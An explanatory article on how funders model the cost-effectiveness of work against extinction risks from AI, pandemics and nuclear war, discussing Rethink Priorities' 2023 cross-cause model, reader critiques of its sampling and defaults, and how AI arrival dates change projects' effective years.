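# How AI timelines shape cost-effectiveness comparisons of AI, biosecurity and nuclear risk work

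## What a cost-effectiveness model of extinction risk calculates

A cost-effectiveness model of extinction risk estimates how much good a sum of money does when spent on making human extinction less likely. Funders and researchers use such models to compare projects aimed at different threats, chiefly artificial intelligence (AI) that escapes human control, engineered pandemics and nuclear war. Some models also measure these projects on the same scale as malaria nets or better conditions for farmed hens.

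Suppose a funder wants to know which of three $10 million proposals would do the most good: a laboratory that works on AI safety, a programme to detect new pathogens early, or a group that works on nuclear arms control. Grantmakers often make this comparison, if only implicitly. Longview Philanthropy's *Emerging Challenges Fund*, which opened in August 2022 and has since closed, granted more than $3.5 million across these three fields. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave out about $34 million in 2025. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calculates that 86% of this went to AI and 7% to biosecurity, and adds that nuclear work used to have a larger presence in the fund's grants. A funder can choose a split like that by intuition, but to defend it with a model, the funder has to estimate how likely each catastrophe is, how much each project lowers that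 likelihood and for how long, and how much is at stake.

### Extinction, existential risk and annual risk

Extinction risk is the probability that humanity dies out in a stated period. Existential risk is broader. Nick Bostrom's definition, quoted in Thorstad (2023), *High risk, low reward*, covers both extinction and "the permanent and drastic destruction of [humanity's] potential for desirable future development". A permanent totalitarian world government would count, even though people would go on living under it. This example appears in Sittler (2018), *The expected value of the long-term future*, which later writers cite as Adamczewski (2017).

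Most of the models compute only extinction risk, even when their makers call it something else. They set all value after the catastrophe to zero, which is correct for extinction but not for a dismal future in which people survive. They therefore count no benefit from a project that mainly guards against permanent dictatorship.

Annual risk is the probability of extinction in a given year, given survival up to that year. This risk compounds, so an annual risk of 0.2229% sustained for a hundred years leaves an 80% chance of survival, or a 20% risk per century. Thorstad cites a similar figure from a 2008 conference in Oxford, where people who study the subject gave a median estimate of 19% for human extinction by 2100.

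### The formula, step by step

Number the coming years 1, 2, 3 and so on. Each year t has an annual risk rₜ and a value vₜ, which humanity realises only if it gets through the year. The chance of getting through year 1 is 1 − r₁. The chance of getting through year 2 as well is (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂). Multiply each year's value by the chance that anyone is there to live it, add up the years, and the result is the expected value of the future of a world w. Muñoz Morán (2023), in *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, writes it out like this:

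E(w) = (1 − r₁)v₁ + (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)v₂ + (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)(1 − r₃)v₃ + …

The sum ends at the time horizon, which is the last year whose value the model includes. If the modeller sets no horizon, the sum continues indefinitely.

A project changes some of the risks. If w′ is the world with the project, the project's value is E(w′) − E(w), the sum with the project minus the sum without it. This value can be negative, for example if a clumsy intervention destabilises politics and makes nuclear war more likely.

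If every year carries the same risk r and the same value v, the sum is a geometric series. Without a time horizon it equals v(1 − r)/r, which is about v/r when r is small. At an annual risk of 0.2%, the expected future is worth about 500 years like the present one. At 0.01%, a twentieth of that risk, it is worth about 10,000 such years, or twenty times as much.

The shortcut, v/r, is also the exact expected value of the current year and all later ones if humanity survives the current year. This value of survival is what humanity would gain by avoiding extinction now.

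A project that removes a fixed amount of extinction risk is worth more when background risk is low. For example, lowering this year's risk by 0.001 percentage points gains 0.005 years of value if annual risk is 0.2%, and 0.1 years if it is 0.01%. But modellers usually assume that a project removes a fraction f of the existing risk r, reasoning that the last bit of a risk is harder to remove than the first. The reduction is then f × r and the stake is v/r, so the project is worth f × v, which doesn't depend on r. Halving one year's risk is therefore worth half a year, whether the risk was 0.2% or 0.01%.

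Sittler attributes this observation to the philosopher Toby Ord. It limits the value of work to reduce extinction risk, which Ord's *Modelling the value of existential risk reduction* (2014) described as "large, but not overwhelming" on this simple model.

The cancellation depends on future risk being the same as present risk. Muñoz Morán works through a case in which annual risk is 0.2229% for a hundred years and then drops to 0.01%. Each year is worth the same, and the time horizon is 10,000 years. Without any project, the future is worth about 5,116.5 years. A project that halves the risk for the first five years raises this to about 5,145.2, a gain of 28.6 years. The gain is this large because the project raises humanity's chance of surviving those five years by roughly half a percent, and about 5,100 years of value depend on surviving them. If risk stayed at 0.2229% permanently, the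 formula would give the same project a gain of about 2.5 years, half the length of the five-year risk reduction. Most of the project's value in the first case therefore comes from a fall in risk a century later that the project did not cause.

### From years of the world to DALYs per $1,000

A gain measured in years of the whole world is hard to compare with the gain from a malaria programme. Health economists measure a programme's benefit by the disability-adjusted life years (DALYs) it averts, where one DALY is one year of healthy life lost. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that advises donors on how to choose between causes, reports every result of its 2023 model as the equivalent of DALYs averted per $1,000.

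The conversion needs a figure for v, the value of one year of the present world. Muñoz Morán assumes about 8 billion people living at 0.85 of full quality, so v is 6.8 billion healthy life years. Halving all extinction risk is far beyond any real project, and Muñoz Morán uses it only as a teaching example. Muñoz Morán considers removing one ten-thousandth of the risk more realistic. Over five years, in the world where risk later drops, that smaller reduction gains about 0.0057 years of the world, or 39 million healthy life years. At a hypothetical cost of $100 million, the project would avert about 390 DALYs per $1,000.

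Every input to that figure is uncertain, and using a best guess for each gives the wrong answer. Suppose a modeller thinks the constant annual risk is equally likely to be 0.2% or 0.01%. The average risk is 0.105%, which makes v/r about 950 years. But v/r is 500 years at the higher risk and 10,000 years at the lower, so its average is 5,250 years, nearly all of it from the low-risk case.

For this reason, many of the models use Monte Carlo simulation. The modeller gives each input a distribution of possible values, and a computer draws one value from each, calculates a result, and repeats this many times. Rethink Priorities' tool initially used 150,000 draws per run. The output is a range of results and their average, which can depend heavily on a few draws in which the future is very long.

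### Three inputs that nobody can look up

To compare causes, a modeller has to divide each year's extinction risk among AI, pathogens, nuclear weapons and any other threats. A biosecurity project then lowers only the risk from pathogens. Rethink Priorities' *Methodology*, the documentation for a 2026 model, calls this division "genuinely uncertain" and adds that small changes in the shares can move significant portions of a budget. The result also depends on timing, which is governed by three inputs.

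An AI timeline is a probability distribution over the year in which transformative AI arrives, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Each run of a simulation draws one arrival year from it. If the danger from AI is concentrated around that date, safety work that produces results afterwards is too late. The date can matter to the other causes too, because a world with such AI may face quite different odds of a pandemic or a nuclear war. It may also change the value of a year. One of Muñoz Morán's growth curves stays flat for a few decades and then rises sharply, "perhaps because of transformative AI". Transformative AI arrives once at most, so there is no past frequency from which to estimate the date. Rethink Priorities' *Frequently asked questions*, written for donors in 2026, calls it plausible that AI becomes transformative within the coming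 decade. That could be before or after a biosecurity programme that needs six years shows results.

Persistence is the number of years for which a project keeps risk below what it would otherwise have been. Muñoz Morán's example of a short-lived effect is a law restricting the computing power available for AI, which the next government repeals after five years. A shield in space against asteroids might work for thousands of years. Lag is the number of years between spending the money and the first reduction in risk. Effective years are those in which a project is lowering a risk that still exists. If a project has a lag of three years and the risk it addresses disappears after ten, it has at most seven effective years, even if its effect would have lasted for fifty.

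Persistence is hard to measure because it depends on what the risk would otherwise have been. Muñoz Morán imagines an action that lowers risk for ten years, where somebody else would have taken the same action in year five. Donors can clearly claim the benefit for years one to four. After that, what happened overlaps with what would have happened anyway, and separating the two requires knowing what the other person would have done, which will not be on record. Muñoz Morán leaves the question to future work.

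The end of the risk period is the date at which a model lets annual risk fall from its present high level to a low one, called the residual risk. In the worked example, the period ends after a hundred years and the residual risk is 0.01%. The idea that risk is high now but will become very low if humanity survives the present period is called the time of perils. The end date is perhaps the hardest of the three inputs to find evidence for, since nobody has observed a technological civilisation survive such a period. Risk could also rise again later. Muñoz Morán suggests the death of the sun or an encounter with hostile aliens as possible causes, and warns that there is very little data to fit any such model to.

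### Where the models come from

Ord's 2014 report started this line of work. Adamczewski's paper extended the model to risks that change over time and populations that grow. Thorstad then used the same model to argue that a high estimate of present risk, on its own, weakens the case for astronomical stakes. All three used centuries as their unit of time, partly for convenience. Sittler's manuscript recommends a period long enough that the risk in it "is not too small to intuitively think about", and most people can form some view of a 10% risk, while a 0.1% risk means little to them.

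A model whose shortest step is a century is far too coarse for AI. It cannot represent the difference between AI arriving in 2030 and AI arriving in 2090, or a law that lasts five years. Muñoz Morán listed near-term AI timelines among the things the earlier models could not handle, and changed the time unit to one year.

That report belongs to a 2023 Rethink Priorities series called CURVE ("Causes and Uncertainty: Rethinking Value in Expectation"). The opening post, *Causes and uncertainty*, sets out two aims for the series. The first was to consider alternatives to expected value maximisation, the rule that one should take the action whose possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability, add up to the most value. The second was to examine what the rule implies, and in particular whether it tells donors to put existential risk ahead of everything else. Rethink Priorities' researchers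 were sceptical that it does so without many contestable assumptions.

The series also produced the cross-cause cost-effectiveness model, a public tool released in November 2023 that let users enter their own distributions. In 2026 Rethink Priorities launched the Cross-Cause Fund, which uses a successor model to divide pooled donations among other charitable funds. The sums are still modest. Nenadov Webster reported in *Cross-Cause Fund* that the first round paid out a little over $700,000.

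## How Rethink Priorities' 2023 model represents risk, projects and time

The cross-cause cost-effectiveness model runs in a web browser. A user picks a project template for global health, farmed animals or extinction risk, keeps or changes its distributions, and gets an estimate of the DALYs the project averts per $1,000. For global health charities, Rethink Priorities took existing estimates from evaluators such as GiveWell and added a range of uncertainty around them. For extinction risk, which fewer people had studied, the team built a simulation that compares the future with and without the project. The team put more work into this part of the model than into the rest.

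Derek Shiller, one of the developers, wrote the announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum and answered much of the criticism in the comments. Much of the public information about the tool's settings comes from those comments.

### One run, from risk to DALYs

Each run of the model starts from the background risk. The user divides the future into risk eras, each with a fixed annual risk, and chooses how long each era lasts and how high its risk is. Someone who believes in a time of perils gives the early eras a high risk and the later ones a very low one. According to a comment on Rethink Priorities' post, the default settings have a third era that ends after 1,000 years and a fourth after that. The post gives no default figures for annual risk, but it mentions that the team assumed a fairly low yearly risk, even where the risk per century is high.

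Suppose, using invented figures, that the annual risk in the first era is 0.2% and the project costs $100 million. The model first draws at random whether the project succeeds, does nothing or backfires. Multiplying the benefit by the chance of success would give the same average, but Rethink Priorities wanted the results to show how often the money achieves nothing, because the rest of the CURVE series examined decision rules for donors who care about that.

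If the project succeeds, the model randomly draws the size of the risk reduction and the number of years it lasts. The tool described one project as cutting "absolute existential risk" by a factor of 0.001 to 0.05 until the project "is rendered obsolete". The word "absolute" is confusing, since the announcement explains that the team measures a project by the proportional reduction in yearly risk. On that reading, a draw of 0.001 lowers the annual risk by a thousandth, from 0.2% to 0.1998%. Once the project is obsolete, the risk returns to the level the user set for the era. Rethink Priorities assumes that a project can affect risk for a few decades but never permanently.

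Suppose the draw is 0.001 for twenty years. Without the project, humanity has a 3.9% chance of dying out in that time. The project lowers this by about 0.004 percentage points, or one chance in 26,000. The model then determines whether that reduction changes the outcome of this run. In almost every run it doesn't, because humanity either would have survived those years anyway or dies out despite the project, and the project scores zero. If the project backfires, it can cause an extinction that would not otherwise have happened, and the score is negative.

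The simulation also includes catastrophes that kill many people without causing human extinction. These are much more frequent than extinction in some of the templates. Shiller wrote that at the default settings, much of the value of both biosecurity and natural disaster work comes from preventing relatively small catastrophes of this kind.

If the project prevents extinction in a run, the model counts the years of human life that follow until humanity dies out from another cause or the run reaches its time horizon, which is the year 3023 by default. Earth's capacity limits the population up to that year. If 8 billion people are alive in every year from 2035 to 3023, the project's score is about 7.9 trillion life-years.

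A user who chooses a much later horizon also sees inputs for the speed at which humanity settles space, the density of stars, and the number of people per star. Settlement spreads at the same constant speed in every direction, so the settled volume and the population grow with the cube of time. The total number of life-years then grows roughly with the fourth power, so a civilisation that lasts ten times as long accumulates about ten thousand times as many. Shiller acknowledged some limits of this part of the model, in which the population can only stay constant or grow cubically, future people are as well off as present ones, and the universe never ends.

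Finally, the tool divides the life-years by the cost. In the example run, 7.9 trillion life-years for $100 million is 79 million DALYs per $1,000. Nearly all the other runs score zero. The tool's headline figure is the average over 150,000 runs.

The first version also showed the cost per DALY, a measure health funders often use. This measure works badly when most runs have no effect, because the cost per DALY in those runs is infinite. Vasco Grilo also pointed out in the comments that inverting the average DALYs per dollar doesn't give the average cost per DALY. After another reader found medians in one unit labelled as the other, Shiller said the team planned to show only DALYs per $1,000.

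### Expressing an AI timeline through other inputs

The model has no input for the year in which transformative AI arrives. Rethink Priorities describes inputs for the risk eras, the project's effects and cost, and the size of the future population. *Cause Prioritization & Global Catastrophic Risk* (Clatterbuck 2024), a talk that presented the tool to an effective altruism conference, also includes no date among the key variables, which are the chance that a project has any effect, the chances that it lowers or raises the risk and by how much, the payoffs, and the cost. Users can still represent an AI timeline, but only by translating it into other inputs.

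AI timelines affect the model's results most directly through its eras. Suppose two users both believe that AI brings a 10% chance of extinction in total, after which the danger is over. One expects all of this risk within ten years and enters a ten-year era with an annual risk of 1.05%. The other expects it to be spread over forty years and enters 0.26%. Both then model the same project, which cuts annual risk by a thousandth for ten years. The project covers the first user's whole dangerous period but only a quarter of the second's, so it prevents about four times as much extinction risk in the first user's model.

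Users can also represent an AI timeline through the years to obsolescence. A user who thinks that today's safety research will be useless once transformative AI exists can set this to the number of years until then.

Shiller gave similar advice to the commenter calebp, who had objected that some projects could lower risk for a very long time, such as by helping to build an aligned superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people that does what its makers intend). Shiller replied that a user who expects this within a hundred years could set the risk very low after the next century and treat the project as a small boost to the eventual discovery. Shiller added that someone might reasonably doubt that aligned superintelligence and extinction are the only possible outcomes, and noted that the model leaves out other lasting changes to the course of the future.

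This kind of translation loses some information because the tool draws its inputs separately, while the arrival date of transformative AI affects several of them at once. If transformative AI comes early, the dangerous era may end early and the project may become obsolete early too. In the tool, long-lived projects are just as common in runs where the danger passes quickly as in runs where it lasts longer, unless the user runs the tool for one arrival date at a time and combines the results by hand. The published description also lists no input for lag, so a user has to approximate a slow start, perhaps by reducing the size or length of the effect.

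The model is least suited to projects that change the AI timeline itself. Replying to a commenter, Shiller confirmed that the model assumes lowering risk in one period leaves later risk unchanged, and gave a pause in AI development as an example of something that lowers risk now but raises it later. The model can represent a pause as a temporary cut in risk, but it leaves out whatever danger the pause postpones. This will tend to overstate the value of policies that mainly buy time.

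Neither the announcement nor Shiller's comments give the lengths of the first two eras or their annual risks. Readers therefore can't work out from the published text which timeline, if any, the default settings imply, such as whether they fit transformative AI arriving in 2030 or in 2090.

### The templates for AI projects

Two of the templates concern AI misalignment, meaning AI systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend. Nuno Sempere quoted the tool's estimate that the smaller project would reduce existential risk "by a factor between 0.000001 and 0.000055" and complained that it had too many zeros.

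The larger template is a megaproject costing $8 billion to $20 billion, with what Sempere described as a 3% chance of success. Another commenter, Michael St Jules, asked whether the 3% was a reduction in risk, which would not be small. Sempere answered that it was the chance of success, and calculated that the project would reduce existential risk by about 0.6% over the next century. Mo Putera then corrected the 3% to 1.9%, because the template gives the project a 2.7% chance of having any effect and a 70% chance that the effect is good. Sempere's calculation had also ignored the other 30%, in which the project backfires.

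Sempere objected that $8 billion should buy more than this. Shiller replied that the team was "somewhat bearish on the ability of money by itself to solve problems". If alignment is very hard, no amount of money may be enough to solve it in the time available. If it's easy, other people will solve it without the project. If the difficulty is in between, somebody still has to persuade companies and governments to adopt the solution, and Shiller thought it mattered whether the money came from insiders, the federal government or a billionaire with no connection to the field. But Shiller conceded that a few billion dollars would probably change things for better or worse, so the template should perhaps have a higher chance of some effect and a lower chance that the effect is good.

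Clatterbuck reported that in surveys, researchers in the field typically expect an effective project to remove between 0.1 and 10 basis points of risk per billion dollars, where a basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point. If Sempere's 0.6% means percentage points, the megaproject removes between 3 and 7.5 basis points per billion. Putera's corrections would lower that, though probably not below the surveyed range. The template therefore looks ordinary for the field, and it seems pessimistic mainly because it splits the effect into a tiny chance of a larger success. However, the surveyed range spans a factor of a hundred, so falling inside it is weak support for the template.

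Another commenter noticed that the megaproject was more likely to fail than the small project, and suggested that more money should make both success and backfire more likely. A developer agreed and said the team would probably update some of the templates.

### Why the average changes sign

With a long time horizon, the model's estimate for a project can be enormously positive in one run of 150,000 samples and enormously negative in the next, even with identical settings. Rethink Priorities disclosed this in the announcement. The average stabilizes only after billions of samples.

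Dan Keys illustrated the problem with a rough guess. If a project has a 1 in 100,000 chance of averting extinction, then it will have an effect in perhaps zero to three of 150,000 samples. (At exactly those odds, there is a 22% chance of zero.) The model draws a value for the future in every sample, but multiplies it by zero wherever the project has no effect. The average therefore depends on a handful of draws from a distribution where one draw can easily be thousands of times larger than another.

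The odds can be much worse than that. In the worked example, a successful project changed the outcome one time in 26,000. If the project also has only a 1.9% chance of success, like the megaproject, it prevents extinction in about one sample in 1.4 million. Most sets of 150,000 samples would then contain no such case, while a billion samples would contain around 700.

Backfires cause the change of sign. According to Shiller, when values vary this much, the most extreme sample determines whether the average is positive or negative. If a quarter of a project's effects are backfires, about a quarter of sample sets will have a negative average. By the same reasoning, about 30% of sample sets for the AI megaproject will have a negative average, because 30% of its effects are bad.

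The variation must come mostly from the model's wide ranges for the speed of expansion and the time until extinction, which are the two most important inputs according to the announcement. Shiller attributed the variation to cubic growth, since a 1% difference in the rate can make a huge difference over 50,000 years. That is correct in absolute numbers of people, but expanding 1% faster gives only about 3% more people at any given date.

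A stable average can mislead users because, unlike one that swings, it gives no sign of a problem. OscarD found this when testing a small biosecurity project. The test set humanity to expand at 90% of the speed of light, extended the future to 100 million years and reduced the annual risk in the fourth era to one in 100 million, but the result never rose above about 1,000 DALYs per $1,000. Shiller attributed this to the samples, which contained some prevented catastrophes but no prevented extinctions, so the vast future OscarD had entered did not affect the result. When Shiller raised the probability of extinction, very large numbers appeared.

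Keys proposed to split the calculation. The computer would spend all 150,000 samples on the value of avoiding extinction. It would work out the probability that the project averts or causes an extinction separately, either by a formula or in its own simulation. In symbols, if p₊ is the probability that the project prevents extinction, p₋ the probability that it causes one, and V the number of life-years at stake, then for a fixed cost:

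expected DALYs per dollar = (p₊ − p₋) × E[V] / cost

The formula leaves out smaller catastrophes, which would need a similar term. It is valid if V has the same average whether the project helps or harms. The user enters p₊ and p₋, so the sign of the result depends only on which is larger, and no longer on luck. The size of the result could still be unstable, because E[V] still depends on a few enormous futures. Keys also suggested simulating only the cases where the project has an effect, which would work for much the same reason.

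OscarD asked whether the team needed random sampling, since the result is roughly a product of a few distributions. Shiller answered that a direct calculation "will work until it doesn't, and then it won't work at all", and that the team expected the model to change. Shiller thought direct calculation would be particularly awkward for the time until extinction across several risk eras, with and without the project, and for the distinction between catastrophes and extinction. OscarD expected these calculations to be easier than Shiller did.

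Michael Dickens, who had worked on the tool as a contractor, had the same idea as OscarD during development, but the team lacked the capacity to implement it. Dickens later wrote code for such calculations in spare time, and it passed a range of tests. Dickens had not tried running the model on it because so much of the model's code treats a distribution as a list of samples. Meanwhile, the developers chose the simpler fix of letting users run billions of samples, which one of them promised within days of the launch.

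### Inputs that should move together

Like the rest of the tool, the formula above assumes that each input is drawn independently, except for a few that the team derived from one another. Rethink Priorities listed this among the model's limitations and warned that unmodelled correlations could be decisive.

Suppose a project prevents extinction in seven samples out of ten million and causes it in three. If the future is worth the same in all ten samples, the project is clearly good. But projects might tend to backfire in worlds where humanity would have spread through space quickly. If the future in those worlds is worth three times as much, the three failures lose nine units of value, the seven successes gain seven, and the project does harm on average. Rethink Priorities gave this correlation between backfire and fast expansion as an example of one that could make the expected value "massively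 negative". It had no particular reason to believe the correlation exists, and nobody seems to have studied it.

Comparisons between two projects have a related problem. Edo Arad pointed out that the tool draws every value separately for each project, including facts about the world that both projects share. Suppose an AI project always cuts extinction risk by twice as much as a biosecurity project. If both faced the same future in each sample, the AI project would have the higher expected benefit every time, however long that future was. With separate draws, the biosecurity project sometimes gets a vast future while the AI project gets a short one, so the comparison looks much less certain than it should. Arad thought this might even change how the projects rank for risk-averse users.

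Agustín Covarrubias, another developer, replied that the tool had previously stored values for reuse to fix the problem, but that the aim was to keep variation between runs small. More samples would help with the averages but would not show how often one project beats another in the same world. That is a large part of what a funder wants to know when comparing two extinction-risk projects, because the value of the future is common to both.

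### The dispute over the defaults

Critics objected to the default values for different reasons. One commenter wrote that the 1,000-year horizon is extremely short for anyone who cares about the long-term future, and several times too long for someone who wants to justify the work by its benefits to the next few generations. A developer replied that the team had been divided and had settled on a compromise. Zach Stein-Perlman thought the settings dramatically understated what humanity could achieve with mature technology. But a later forum post, *Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective?*, approved of the cut-off in 3023, arguing that the measurable effects of interventions fade to nothing over years or decades, so nobody should credit a project with benefits in the very distant future.

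Another reader observed that a project to prevent natural disasters scored about as well as the two AI misalignment projects, although natural disasters are very unlikely to cause extinction. The reader concluded that the default values for extinction-risk projects deserved very little trust. Shiller agreed, but defended the result. Shiller argued that over a 1,000-year horizon, a project can score well by preventing smaller disasters, and that people who rank AI far higher usually do so because they count effects beyond 1,000 years.

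Shiller's general reply was that the defaults are only starting points. The team had planned to supply numbers that reflected the best evidence and expert opinion, but had trouble agreeing on them and "decided instead to explicitly stand back from the defaults". The remaining values are team members' guesses, and Shiller admitted that the process behind them was not always systematic.

Calebp thought a disclaimer was not enough, arguing that many users will keep the tool's default values, including some of those Rethink Priorities most wants to influence. Calebp suggested commissioning values from researchers who could explain their choices. Shiller called the criticism fair and proposed letting users switch between several sets of defaults based on different people's views.

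Calebp seems right about how people will use the tool. Filling it in properly requires opinions on the annual risk of extinction centuries from now, which few donors have. The comments also show that even attentive readers treated the default results as Rethink Priorities' findings. Offering several sets of values, each with a named source, would at least let donors see which disagreement the answer depends on. The question also mattered in practice because Rethink Priorities planned to choose among its own projects using the tool's other main part, which estimates the value of research projects in global health and animal welfare. Some outside organisations had also looked at the model closely, though Shiller could not say which.

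### "Existential" risk that is only extinction

The tool's text used "existential risk" and "extinction" interchangeably. It described projects as lowering existential risk but gave each year in its eras a probability of extinction. A commenter on Rethink Priorities' post objected that an existential catastrophe and extinction could each happen without the other. The commenter's examples were permanent totalitarianism, which people would survive, and a scenario in the later eras, centuries from now, in which humans could die out while benevolent AI successors carry on, which some people would not regard as a catastrophe.

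Shiller clarified that the model separates extinction from smaller catastrophes but includes no outcomes that are as bad as extinction and leave people alive. This omission probably matters more for AI than for pandemics or nuclear war. In the same comments, Ryan Greenblatt argued that most existential risk is not extinction, and that what matters is who or what ends up controlling the world's resources, with AI takeover as the main danger. On that view, a safety project could prevent an AI takeover and the model would give it no value, because humanity would have survived the takeover.

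A user who agrees with Greenblatt can enter the probability of any permanent catastrophe in the boxes marked "extinction". A world under AI control then has zero value in the results, which is a strong assumption about a future that might contain billions of people.

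## AI timelines: what the arrival date changes in a model

Rethink Priorities' 2023 tool has no explicit arrival date for transformative AI. A modeller who includes one has to decide what it changes, and there are four possibilities.

The AI arrival date can set the year in which humanity faces the danger from AI itself. It can mark the end of the risk period, after which pandemics and nuclear war are much less likely to cause extinction. It can set when a project becomes obsolete and stops working, although the risk remains. It can also change the value of all non-AI work through an AI multiplier, a single factor that the modeller applies to the finished estimate. A model can include several of these effects.

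In the survival formula, the danger from AI adds a large risk to a single year. The end of the risk period lowers the annual risk in every later year, with or without the project. Obsolescence changes only the world with the project, where the annual risk rises back to what it would have been without the project. The multiplier scales the result without changing the formula.

Obsolescence and the end of the risk period both stop a project's benefits on the same date, but the end of the risk period also makes survival worth more. If AI cuts total annual risk from 0.2% to 0.01%, preventing extinction before the arrival date is worth about twenty times as much as it is if AI only makes the project obsolete and the risk stays at 0.2%. A one-off 10% risk from AI lowers this value by about 10%, because people who avoid a pandemic in 2031 still have to survive AI's arrival.

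### One-off and yearly risks

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom distinguished "state risks" from "step risks". A state risk comes from being in a vulnerable condition, such as a world with large nuclear arsenals, and adds up for as long as the condition lasts. A step risk comes from a single event, such as the creation of the first superintelligent AI. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) applies this distinction to the question of which arrival date would be safest. It treats AI as a step risk because, soon after a superintelligence exists, either it has caused a catastrophe or it can prevent all the others, so the total risk stops rising.

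Entering a one-off risk as a steady annual one can distort the total when the arrival date changes. Suppose a modeller spreads a 10% risk from AI over forty years, at 0.26% a year, then moves the arrival date to ten years from now without changing the annual risk. The total risk from AI falls to 2.6%, although AI has become no safer. If the modeller instead puts the whole 10% in the year of arrival, the total stays at 10% whatever the date.

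The 10% figure may not hold if AI arrives early, because there would be less time for safety research. The 2022 paper guesses that a superintelligence built that year would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each further year of research lowers that chance by about one percentage point. At that rate, eliminating the risk would take about fifty years.

Delaying AI also exposes humanity to other existential dangers for longer. The paper takes its figures for these from Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020), which puts the existential risk from nuclear war at 1 in 1,000 per century and gives the same figure for climate change and for other environmental damage. With natural risks and natural pandemics added, the total is about 0.003% a year. On these figures, a year's delay removes about 300 times as much risk as it adds, and humanity could wait a thousand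 years without adding much risk from these other dangers.

Risks from other new technologies weaken the case for delaying AI. Ord estimates a 1 in 30 chance that engineered pandemics will cause an existential catastrophe this century, 1 in 30 for unforeseen man-made dangers, and 1 in 50 for other man-made dangers. Together that's about 8%, close to Ord's 10% for AI. The paper concludes that if these risks are larger than AI's, or growing, the earlier arrival of superintelligence might lower total risk, because an aligned superintelligence would help humanity survive them.

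The case for delay is stronger on the paper's own numbers than this conclusion suggests. A risk of 8% a century, spread evenly, is less than 0.1% a year, which is under a tenth of the one percentage point that a year of safety research is supposed to remove. But the one-point figure is a guess, which the paper defends by arguing that it only needs to be right to within a factor of ten. That's true for the comparison with asteroids and nuclear war, but not for the comparison with the other new technologies, because delay would roughly break even if research removed only a tenth of a point a year. Delay could also make the eventual transition more dangerous. One of the paper's examples is computing power becoming so cheap in the meantime that many small groups can build a superintelligence.

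### Effective years in an invented example

Pandemic and nuclear risk accrue by the year. If the arrival of AI ends the risk period, an early arrival leaves fewer years in which a project can reduce them. Say that AI arrives T years from now, and that the project has a lag of L years and a persistence of P years. Then:

effective years = the smaller of P and T − L

If AI arrives before the lag is over, the project has no effective years at all.

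Consider an invented biosecurity project. The annual risk of extinction from pandemics is 0.05%, and the project cuts it by 1%. The money takes three years to have any effect, and the effect lasts for twenty. In each effective year, the project lowers extinction risk by 1% of 0.05%, which is 0.0005 percentage points. (The 0.05% is invented too, but Ord's 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics comes to about 0.03% a year if spread evenly over a century.)

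| AI arrives in | Effective years | Fall in extinction risk |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 2 | 0.001 percentage points (1 in 100,000) |
| 13 years | 10 | 0.005 percentage points (1 in 20,000) |
| 30 years | 20 | 0.01 percentage points (1 in 10,000) |

The project prevents ten times as much extinction risk if AI arrives in thirty years as it does if AI arrives in five, although the yearly danger is the same in both cases. Any arrival date more than 23 years away gives the same result, because the project's effect has ended by then.

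The lag matters most when timelines are short. Muñoz Morán's 2023 report assumes, for simplicity, that projects lower risk without delay. If AI arrives in five years, that assumption gives the example project five effective years instead of two, which makes it look two and a half times as good. The assumption makes no difference if AI arrives in thirty years.

A one-off AI risk doesn't shrink in this way. A safety project that removes a ten-thousandth of a 10% extinction risk lowers that risk by 0.001 percentage points whether AI arrives in five years or in twenty, provided its results are ready and still apply by then. With the same lag and persistence as the biosecurity project, it would do nothing if AI arrived in two years, before its results were ready, or in thirty, seven years after they had gone out of date.

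### Why one date isn't enough

If a modeller thinks AI is equally likely to arrive in 5 years or in 30, the biosecurity project has either 2 or 20 effective years, for an average of 11. But a model that uses only the average arrival date, 17.5 years away, gives the project 14.5 effective years, about a third too many.

The average date overstates the project's effective years here because nothing after year 23 counts, so a late arrival can't make up for the years lost to an early one. With other odds, the average date understates them. If AI is equally likely to arrive in one year or in nine, the average date is five years away, which gives two effective years. The correct average is three, because the project has six effective years if AI arrives in nine years and zero, not a negative number, if it arrives in one.

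For any timeline, the modeller can calculate the expected number of years the project would work during the risk period. This is the sum, over each year in which the project would be working (here years 4 to 23), of the probability that the risk period hasn't ended yet. If the risk period is equally likely to last 5 or 30 years, that probability is 100% in years 4 and 5 and 50% in each of the next eighteen years, so the total is 2 + 9 = 11 years.

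### When early arrival doesn't shrink the other risks

All of this depends on AI's arrival ending the danger. That is true almost by definition in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, which is about a superintelligence that could eliminate every other risk if it is aligned. Transformative AI, by contrast, only has to change the world as much as the industrial revolution, which did not end man-made dangers.

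If pandemic risk stays at 0.05% after AI arrives and the project keeps working, it has 20 effective years whatever the arrival date. A modeller may also be unsure whether the danger will continue after AI arrives. If AI arrives in five years and there is a one in three chance that the danger continues, the project has 8 effective years on average instead of 2.

AI's arrival might even raise the other risks, for example by enabling many more people to design pathogens or by upsetting the balance between nuclear powers. Suppose AI arrives in five years, and pandemic risk is then ten times as high for ten years before dropping to almost nothing. The biosecurity project lowers extinction risk by 0.001 percentage points before arrival and by another 0.05 afterwards, about five times as much in total as if AI took thirty years to arrive. Even if the risk only doubled for those ten years, the project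 would be slightly more valuable with early arrival than with late arrival. The calculation assumes that the project still removes 1% of the risk when AI has helped to design the pathogens. That seems doubtful for a stockpile of existing vaccines, and more plausible for masks and ventilation.

Other dangers can also affect the risk from AI. The 2022 paper suggests that a war between great powers, even one that humanity survives, would make it harder for countries to cooperate on AI and encourage them to race. So a project that makes such a war less likely would also lower the one-off risk from AI. An early arrival of AI wouldn't shrink that part of the project's value in the same way.

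### Counting the same arrival twice

A modeller can use an AI multiplier to account for transformative AI without working through any of these cases. Rethink Priorities' 2026 fund model, for example, has a 40% AI discount. But applying a multiplier to an estimate that already includes the effect of an early arrival counts that effect twice.

If AI would make the biosecurity project obsolete, and has an equal chance of arriving in 5 years or in 30, the project has 11 effective years on average, compared with 20 without AI. If the main calculation ignores AI, the right multiplier is 11/20, or 0.55. If the main calculation already stops the project's effect when AI arrives, the right multiplier is 1. A modeller who stops the effect and also multiplies by 0.55 gets about 6 effective years instead of 11, and so undervalues the project by 45%.

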